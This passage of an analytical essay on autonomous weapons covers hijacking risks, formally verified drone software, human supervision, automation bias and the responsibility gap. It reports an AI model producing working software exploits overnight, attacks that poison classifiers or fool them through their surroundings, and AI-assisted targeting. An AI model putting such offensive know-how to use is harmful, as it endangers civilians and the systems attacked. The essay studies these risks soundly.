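Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration for DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in which hackers got into an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, took control and flew it back to their own base. They could not do this with the verified quadcopter. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that hackers might still interrupt the verified quadcopter's camera through its unprotected Wi-Fi, but could not reach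 the flight controls.

A hostile intelligence service could spend longer than six weeks on an attack, but the hackers had the source code and all the design documents, which an enemy would usually have to steal. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Kathleen Fisher concludes, more cautiously than some press reports, that systems built this way could be "significantly more secure than current norms".

HACMS also makes the risk of hijacking depend less on a system's complexity. If a large, buggy program runs in a sealed compartment, its flaws do not endanger the rest of the aircraft. Security then depends mainly on the parts that can steer, fire or pass on orders, and engineers can try to keep those small.

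### What a proof leaves out

A proof holds only if its assumptions do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors are correct, that the kernel has started up properly, and that devices able to write directly to memory do not misbehave. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing, where an outsider learns something from how long an operation takes. seL4's developers add that not every property has been proven for every type of computer.

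The HACMS team assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, and acknowledged that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker steals such a user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly points out that the guarantees for the quadcopter's autopilot stop malformed messages, but not harmful messages that are correctly formed.

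The camera is the bigger problem for autonomous weapons. The quadcopter's camera software ran in an untrusted compartment. It outlined objects of a chosen colour, a crude version of the target recognition that an autonomous weapon depends on. Isolating the compartment protects the flight controls, but if the weapon attacks whatever the camera software marks as a tank, an attacker can choose the weapon's targets without leaving the compartment.

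Nobody can define mathematically what a tank looks like in every possible picture, so no proof can show that a classifier always recognises one. Engineers can prove that a computer runs a network exactly as they built it, but the network may still misclassify pictures.

An enemy may be able to make an autonomous weapon misbehave by changing its surroundings, without breaking into it. The philosopher David Danks calls this "passive hacking" in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* For example, pieces of tape on a stop sign have made the vision software of self-driving cars read it as a speed limit sign. Danks thinks developers can only try to make such tricks not worth the effort.

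An attacker could also work through suppliers, tampering with a chip or with the images used to train a classifier before the weapon is built. Compartments help if the tampered part has little authority. In one HACMS test, a simulated attack hidden in the camera software failed to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. A verified component could similarly hold a weapon to a time limit or a maximum number of shots, whatever its camera software reported. This would limit how many targets a hijacker could hit, but it would not stop him from choosing the wrong ones.

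### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In 2015, Klincewicz expected every major military and intelligence service to employ professional hackers. AI can now do some of their work. In spring 2026, the American company Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training had asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost never turned them into attacks on its own.

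Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to its Mythos model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, one of them 27 years old, and that Anthropic then limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including the makers of widely used software. But flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that all eight freely downloadable models tested also detected one of the flaws. Detecting a known flaw is easier than finding it first, but this head start is still unlikely to last long.

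Repairs have lagged behind discoveries. Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger hostile to Anthropic, cites company figures of 1,587 confirmed flaws and only 75 fixes. He suspects the company of holding fixes back, since another of its models patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities for business customers in three weeks. A more innocent explanation may be that repairs take people's time. The software company Red Hat says finding flaws is half the battle, and checking and repairing them at scale is the other half.

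Before a weapon enters service, AI probably helps the weapon's developers more than attackers, because the developers have the source code and can keep searching until they stop finding flaws. Once the weapon is in service, AI may help the enemy more. An army with thousands of drones in storage has to test the new software and update every drone, perhaps by hand, while an attacker can search a captured drone for a flaw that is still there. GAO's example of the programme that fixed 1 flaw in 20 suggests that finding more flaws will not help an army that does not repair them.

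AI could help defenders in a more lasting way by reducing the work needed to prove software correct. The original proof of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors at once, leaving fewer flaws for attackers or defenders to find.

### The supposed conflict in the American directive

The wording of the 2012 directive does not support Klincewicz's claim that its demand for few failures conflicts with its demand for resistance to tampering. The first demand covers failures that let unauthorised parties take control, so it includes security. The second does not require the protective measures to defeat every attacker.

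HACMS shows that the same measures can improve both safety and security. A programming language that prevents memory errors removes a cause of accidental crashes and a way for hackers to get in. The test pilots noticed no difference in how the rebuilt helicopter flew.

Some safety features can also create security risks. An off switch lets an operator stop a weapon that is attacking the wrong people, but Danks warns that the enemy will try hard to use it too. He would have a person decide whether to launch the weapon, and accepts that nobody may be able to recall it afterwards.

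### Cutting the radio link

The most drastic protection is to give the weapon no radio link. Klincewicz accepts that this would make hijacking difficult, if not impossible, even if the software were full of bugs. But the weapon could not respond to new orders, so he sees a use for it only in places like deserts and the open sea. He also worries that nobody could be held responsible for its mistakes.

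In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards drones that can operate in isolation. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with noise, so it works even against perfect software. The HACMS team acknowledged that no design could prevent jamming. Russia's V2U, the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia and the Ukrainian drones in the test near Bakhmut could all reportedly attack without a link to an operator. Terminal guidance is a more limited response to jamming.

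Klincewicz notes that even an isolated weapon might need satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can imitate. The Zaporizhzhia drones navigated by terrain images instead. Armies can therefore send isolated weapons into cities, where the situation is most likely to change after launch and being unable to recall them is most dangerous.

A weapon with a radio link also needs a rule for what to do when the link fails. If it may attack only while it receives permission, the enemy can disable it by jamming. If it may attack unless someone recalls it, jamming blocks the recall and the attack goes ahead. The first rule is safer for civilians, but an army under heavy jamming has a strong reason to choose the second. A timer that disarms the weapon after a few minutes needs no link and limits the danger under either rule.

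Both armies use some drones that avoid the problem by trailing a thin optical fibre back to the operator. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, and the operator can call off the attack until the last moment. But the fibre limits how far the drone can fly and can snag or break, so it cannot replace radio everywhere.

Isolation does not stop someone from tampering with a weapon before launch. In another HACMS test, the attackers planted a virus through a USB socket. GAO similarly described a weapon that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access. An isolated weapon can still be deceived by what its camera picks up.

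### How likely a hijacking would have to be

Klincewicz admits that he assumes hijacked weapons would do far more harm than soldiers' misconduct. A simple calculation shows what he would have to establish.

Suppose an army has N engagements in a war. Soldiers wrongfully kill an average of h people per engagement, and machines kill m. Using machines then avoids N(h − m) deaths. If there is a probability p that an enemy hijacks the machines during the war and kills L people with them, hijacking adds an expected pL deaths. The two effects cancel out when

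p = N(h − m) / L.

If soldiers wrongfully kill h = 0.02 people per engagement and machines m = 0.01, then over 10,000 engagements soldiers would wrongfully kill 200 people and machines 100, a difference of 100. If a hijacking would kill 1,000, the break-even probability of a hijacking over those engagements is 100/1,000, or 10%, and machines do less harm on average below that. All these figures are invented, and changing them changes the answer a great deal.

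| Assumptions | Deaths avoided | Deaths per hijacking | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Smaller hijacking | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Larger hijacking | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Machines only slightly better (m = 0.019) | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Only 1,000 engagements | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Machines no better (m = 0.02) | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

The number of weapons one attacker can take over matters most. Suppose the army uses 10,000 single-use drones, one per engagement, and a shared flaw lets an enemy seize them all and kill one person with each. The break-even probability is then only 1%. Doubling the fleet would not change this, because it would double both the deaths avoided and the deaths from a hijacking. But if the enemy could reach only 100 drones at a time, one hijacking would kill 100 people, and even a certain hijacking would only cancel the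 benefit. An army can help limit how many drones an attacker reaches by giving groups of drones different keys and software and by keeping stored drones disconnected.

Isolation makes hijacking less likely but also prevents recall. Suppose that with a radio link the chance of a hijacking is 10% and machines cause an expected 200 deaths, as many as soldiers do. Cutting the link lowers the chance to 1% and saves 90 lives on average. If the loss of recall raises m from 0.01 to 0.015, the expected total is 160 deaths and isolation is worthwhile. If it raises m to 0.02, the total is 210, which is worse than using soldiers.

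The calculation treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as no worse than 1,000 spread over a war, and a government might reasonably disagree. It also assumes that nobody hijacks the weapons soldiers use now. GAO's findings suggest somebody could hijack them, so only the additional risk of hijacking should count against autonomous weapons.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk of mass hijacking. The lack of any known case involving armed drones is only mildly reassuring, because an enemy that had found a way to hijack them would have good reason to save it for a major attack.

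## Human supervision as a safeguard

A person supervising an autonomous weapon may notice that it has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, or that someone has tampered with it, and stop it before anyone dies. How much a supervisor can do depends on what they can see, how long they have to act and whether the weapon still responds to their commands.

### Three arrangements

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the usual names for three levels of human control. When a person is "in the loop", the weapon attacks only what that person has selected. When a person is "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets, but the person can halt an attack. When people are "out of the loop", they set the mission, and the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own.

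| Arrangement | What the person typically sees | Time to decide | What the person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: approves each attack | Video or other sensor data on one target | Seconds to hours | The attack, until launch and sometimes later |
| On the loop: can veto attacks | Symbols on a radar screen, often many at once | Seconds to a few minutes | Any shot not yet fired, and all later ones |
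| Out of the loop: sets the mission | Maps and intelligence about the area | Hours or days, all before launch | Nothing, if the weapon has no radio link |

The first arrangement doesn't always let people change their minds. It includes fire-and-forget missiles because a person picks the target, but people may be unable to recall one a second after launch. It also takes a lot of people. According to CSIS, three to six people typically run a single Ukrainian or Russian drone strike, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

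An army with thousands of drones will want each person to supervise many of them. If one operator watched 20 drones and each drone proposed an attack every ten minutes, the operator would have 30 seconds for each decision. Someone who only sets the mission may have far more time to think, but their information gets older after launch, and a street that was empty in the morning's pictures may have a market in it by noon.

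### Meaningful control and appropriate judgement

Many campaigners and governments want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), setting two conditions. First, the machine's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both its abilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

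If the drone in Zaporizhzhia attacked propane tanks wherever its software recognised them, it failed the first condition, because its behaviour did not depend on whether the tanks served a military purpose. A ship's gun might meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, as long as the crew know its limits and switch it on only against missiles. Others who use the phrase "meaningful human control" want a person to approve every attack, so two governments can both support it and still disagree about which weapons it allows.

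The United States prefers a different standard. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, tasks and places. The judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A separate note by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can therefore assess the situation and decide to launch a weapon, which then operates autonomously. American policy thus allows all three arrangements, although news reports have often suggested otherwise.

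The officials also had a good argument for choosing the word "judgement", which is that an operator who approves by reflex whatever the machine recommends has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. The weakness of the American standard is that it sets no minimum level of judgement. If an officer thinks hard for an hour and then sends a drone to search a city for six hours, a lawyer could call that appropriate judgement.

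Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, or break off or request operator input before continuing. The controls must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the weapon's, show the weapon's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

### Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2026

The department issued the directive in November 2012 to reduce the risk of unintended attacks. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the directive listed human error, failures in human-machine interaction, coding errors and enemy hacking among the possible causes. The directive also required an extra review for some weapons but left the review's scope and purpose unclear. According to Lawfare, some department leaders saw the review as a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all.

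The department tried to clear up this confusion in January 2023. The new version had 24 pages instead of 15, included a flowchart to help officials work out which weapons need the review, and set up a working group to oversee the process. It kept the standard of appropriate judgement, and Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, head of the policy office, calling the revision "not a major policy change".

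Weapons that need the review must get approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against attack, provided they target only equipment. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. Congress has since required a yearly report on approvals and notice of any waiver.

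On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the next revision, due by 3 September. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them as needed. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it does not order the department to drop that standard.

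Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the department might do so in effect. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more definite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise the weapons, interrupt them and switch them to manual control. The weapons would also have to give operators enough data to monitor them and record how they selected targets. These provisions would bind the department only if Congress passed them.

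No updated directive has appeared in public, nor has any report that the department missed the deadline. The secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so the committees may know more than the public does.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to the doctrine, people currently initiate actions, but in future systems AI will initiate them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true, since the official was describing current practice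 and the doctrine concerns the future.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after a Patriot's computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

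Critics of automation see these deaths as proof that a human veto can be worthless. The people supervising the weapons had little to go on except the computer's own mistaken label. Defenders answer that nobody can intercept a ballistic missile by hand, and that Patriots did stop Iraqi missiles in the same war. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that the army had set up the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but its batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a low rate of false alarms was dangerous. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

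The American cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 seems to support the opposite conclusion. The navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. He had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Defenders of automation conclude that the computer was right and frightened people misread it. Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment is part of this argument.

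Critics of automation reply that the system also helped to mislead the crew, through Fleischman's mixed-up radar label and through its displays. The large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude, so during a gun battle with Iranian boats a sailor had to read a series of numbers off a small display and work out whether they were rising or falling.

A general rule to trust the computer would have helped the Vincennes's crew judge the airliner's course, but it would not have saved the Tornado. A supervisor has to know when the machine is wrong, and neither crew had much time to check.

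### Automation bias in experiments

The Patriot crews may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. Psychologists can measure this by giving people a computer aid that is usually right and then making it fail.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of such events when it failed to point them out. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments in front of them were correct and contradicted it.

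Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later studied the same problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aeroplanes as friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected how much they relied on AI.

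*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, studied simulated decisions to kill. Participants controlling a simulated drone briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to say whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, so their accuracy fell well below what they had achieved alone.

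The participants were students and members of the public who had no training in the task, and nobody died if they were wrong. Soldiers might do better because they know their equipment, or worse because they are tired and under fire. Relying on an aid is also sensible when it is usually right, and the robot's advice was much worse than any army would knowingly accept.

Even a biased supervisor can save lives. If a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, 10 of them on civilians, a supervisor who accepts bad proposals as often as Skitka's students did would stop three or four of the ten. But a commander who assumes the supervisor will catch all ten may send the weapon into a crowded area, where it proposes many more attacks on civilians.

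### Twenty seconds for each target

Even careful people check targets badly when they have too many. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system, which six Israeli intelligence officers described in accounts published by +972 in April 2024. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war in Gaza, and that a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time.

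If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not fighters. Checking only that a target is male, as he did, would remove just the women among them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Formally, this is the first and strictest of the three arrangements, since an officer approves every target.

The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify suspected fighters, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the records. But six people had inside knowledge of the system they described, and the army's general description of its procedures does not show how long anyone spent on each name.

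US Central Command claimed that American forces, with help from AI, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran in early 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Главком, relaying a Washington Post report, said the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in that time.

The public figures do not show how carefully people checked each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners could have prepared many of the strikes weeks earlier. A strike during the war hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. The Pentagon announced an investigation. It is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing that target, and people working from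 an old map could have made the same mistake.

### A Ranger's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, makes the case for human judgement by describing a time when his own judgement failed. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

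Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he wants it only to inform the decision. He gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, a soldier can weigh intentions and social cues, whereas a computer only compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify.

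A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that the story supports their case. Ramos had elite soldiers, air support and good communications, and he still got it wrong. Others in his position have killed people by mistake, and by the estimates Heller cites, such mistakes account for many civilian deaths. Anyone arguing for human judgement has to show that it works better than the alternative, and an honest account of a failure does not show that.

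But the reply does not show that a machine would have done better. Every input Ramos had pointed the same way, so a machine with the same inputs might have fired sooner. A check that did not depend on his men's expectations would have helped. A machine could provide one without any power to fire, for example by warning that friendly troops might be at the location. The automation bias experiments suggest that people would often listen to such a warning. If they trust a warning to hold fire too readily, they are less likely to kill a civilian, but soldiers can still die if the enemy really is there.

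### What makes supervisors better

Adding a second supervisor did not help when Skitka's team tested it in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Two people working together missed events and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not help them notice events that the computer had missed.

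Letting people experience the machine's mistakes may work better than describing them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though this did not fully protect them from following a false one. An army could do the same by putting wrong classifications into exercises without warning.

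The design of the display also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave 18 people a simulated targeting task. Some versions of the software recommended which unit should attack which target, while another only organised the information. When the software was usually reliable, its errors harmed decisions more if it made recommendations than if it only organised information. The researchers advised designers who could not guarantee perfect recommendations to let users inspect the underlying data. Inspecting data takes time, so this advice suits a planner choosing tomorrow's targets better than a Patriot crew.

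Workload may be the easiest thing to change. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people with two other tasks to do often missed the failures of an automated system that was otherwise consistently reliable. When they had only the system to watch, they caught nearly all of them. This suggests limiting how many weapons one person supervises and giving that person no other job. Armies will like this remedy least, because they want autonomy partly so that they need fewer people.

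All of these were small laboratory studies. To find out whether the same measures work in service, an army would have to record what its supervisors approve, what they stop and how often they are wrong. Not all American programmes plan for this. In October 2026, the GAO reported on a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Senate committee's draft bill would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give researchers their first large set of cases from real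 operations.

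## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Supervisors will miss some of a weapon's mistakes, and a weapon without a radio link has no supervisor after launch. When such a weapon kills civilians, their families will want to know who is to blame. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that often nobody would be to blame.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias described this problem for learning machines in general. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so neither can fairly be blamed. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where somebody ought to answer for a harm but nobody fairly can.

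### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) turned this gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

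1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, and above all for the deaths of civilians.
2. The people who programmed an autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for what it decides to do.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. Nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow gives several reasons for the first premise. An army that kills people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If prosecutors had nobody to charge, the law of war would restrain armies much less. He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, so his premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for that reason.

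The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place, and armies would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does, and he could be punished for a decision he did not control.

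Sparrow holds that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could lock up or destroy a robot, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering as a result. If engineers ever built a robot whose suffering mattered as much as a person's, sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. Children can make their own decisions in battle, so the adults who send them are not fully in control, but the children do not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015) think this comparison undermines his argument. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. Nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people those children killed. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive alone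 is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive.

They are right about Kony, but arming children is wrong whatever happens afterwards. Blame is less clear if a commander had good reason to think the weapon was fit for its task.

### Deliberate crimes and honest mistakes

Sparrow's aircraft has something like beliefs and desires of its own, unlike the Harpy and the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia. In 2007 he acknowledged that existing weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also conceded that some autonomous weapons then in development would probably have no agency and could be seen as carrying out their users' intentions. His original argument therefore does not apply to most of the weapons that armies have or will soon have.

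Ann-Katrien Oimann's survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, the engineer is responsible. The hard cases are those in which a weapon does harm that nobody intended or caused through carelessness.

Suppose an army has tested a drone thoroughly and found that it rarely makes mistakes. A commander lawfully sends it at night to a road that military convoys use and that civilians have been warned to avoid. A bus driver takes a wrong turn onto the road, the drone's classifier mistakes the bus for a troop carrier, and the drone attacks, killing twelve passengers.

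### Whether the machine decides anything

Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that Sparrow misdescribes the machine. He says it makes no sense to claim that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Either the weapon is a genuine agent, which can bear responsibility and may have rights or interests, or it is a social institution in physical form, the product of many people's choices. In the second case, working out who is responsible is like any other problem of collective action. Robillard writes that there are no killer robots, "just us", at the end of *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017).

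But someone can make a decision without being fully responsible for it, as children do. Simpson and Müller cite the two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England in 1993. If their parents could not have foreseen it, perhaps nobody was fully responsible. Robillard's description does fit the drone that hit the bus, because its software compared a score with a threshold, and people had chosen the threshold, the training images and the road.

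Some philosophers take the idea of a responsible machine seriously. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future robots could respond to blame by correcting their own errors, without feeling pain, and that punishing them would not be absurd. It cites an experiment in which 65% of people held a robot accountable to some degree after it wrongly told them they had lost a game. But a punishment that consists of correcting errors is hard to tell apart from a repair, and it would probably mean little to the passengers' families.

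If the drone is only a tool, it seems natural to hold the person who used it responsible. Nathan Wood writes in *Reply to “Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024) that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows. Himmelreich bases the commander's responsibility on control, since the commander could have chosen not to deploy the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that the commander can foresee that an autonomous weapon may make errors, and concludes that we can blame the commander for them. A Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap.

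These arguments show that the commander is responsible for the launch, but not that he is to blame for the deaths. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, but we don't blame a careful driver when a child runs out from behind a van. A person who knowingly takes a risk must be able to justify taking it, and the commander in the example can.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the distinction to people working with swarms of robots. The gaps arise when nobody deserves blame, when the people involved cannot explain a decision, when officials give the public no explanation, or when nobody is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. In the bus case, nobody deserves blame. The commander can explain the launch, though perhaps nobody can explain why the network mistook that bus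 for a troop carrier. An army can avoid the other two gaps by publishing its investigations and making specific people responsible for preventing errors.

### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks armies already know how to divide responsibility, because a military hierarchy assigns it to people at different levels and limits what each may decide. If autonomous weapons operate within that hierarchy, their creators and their military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what the weapons do.

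Scholars disagree about how much of the responsibility belongs to the weapon's designers. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), John Forge holds designers responsible for providing a means to kill, but he holds them responsible for a particular killing only if they had reason to expect that the weapon would be used in that war. He does not blame Paul Mauser, who designed a rifle in 1898, for the massacres that German killing squads later carried out with it in the Soviet Union. Jai Galliott thinks designers keep some responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills innocent people, because they know that its programming may be imperfect. On either view, designers who sell a drone to an army at war would bear some responsibility for the bus.

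Oimann warns that sharing responsibility in this way can lead to blaming an officer merely for his rank. An officer normally trains the soldiers he commands, but other people determine most of a weapon's behaviour before he receives it, and he may not know enough about the software to foresee what it will do. In the bus case, there is no blame to share if the designer, the tester and the commander all did their jobs properly.

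Another possibility is to blame the group as a whole. According to Oimann, Sven Nyholm compares a military robot to a child who gardens under a parent's supervision. The robot acts as part of a team, and the people who start and supervise the team's work are responsible for it. This comparison fits a drone that an operator is watching better than one that has flown beyond radio range.

Groups can also do things for which no member seems responsible, even without machines. Suppose three officers have to decide whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and an attack needs a yes to both.

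| | Is the target military? | Is the harm acceptable? | Would this officer attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on each question separately, the attack goes ahead although two of the three oppose it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about such procedures. Unless one person determines the decision, the procedure leaves a responsibility gap or fragmentation, in which different people answer for different parts of the outcome. An army can give one commander the final word, but if he relies on a classifier's score and an analyst's estimate of civilian harm, he answers for judgements he did not make.

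*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) blames institutions instead, arguing that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. Bo also does not accept that gaps are inevitable. Many are avoidable, because an army can decide who approves the training images, who sets the threshold and who investigates a bad strike, and it can keep records of all three. But the army in the bus example could have done all of this and still killed the passengers.

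### Failures that are nobody's fault

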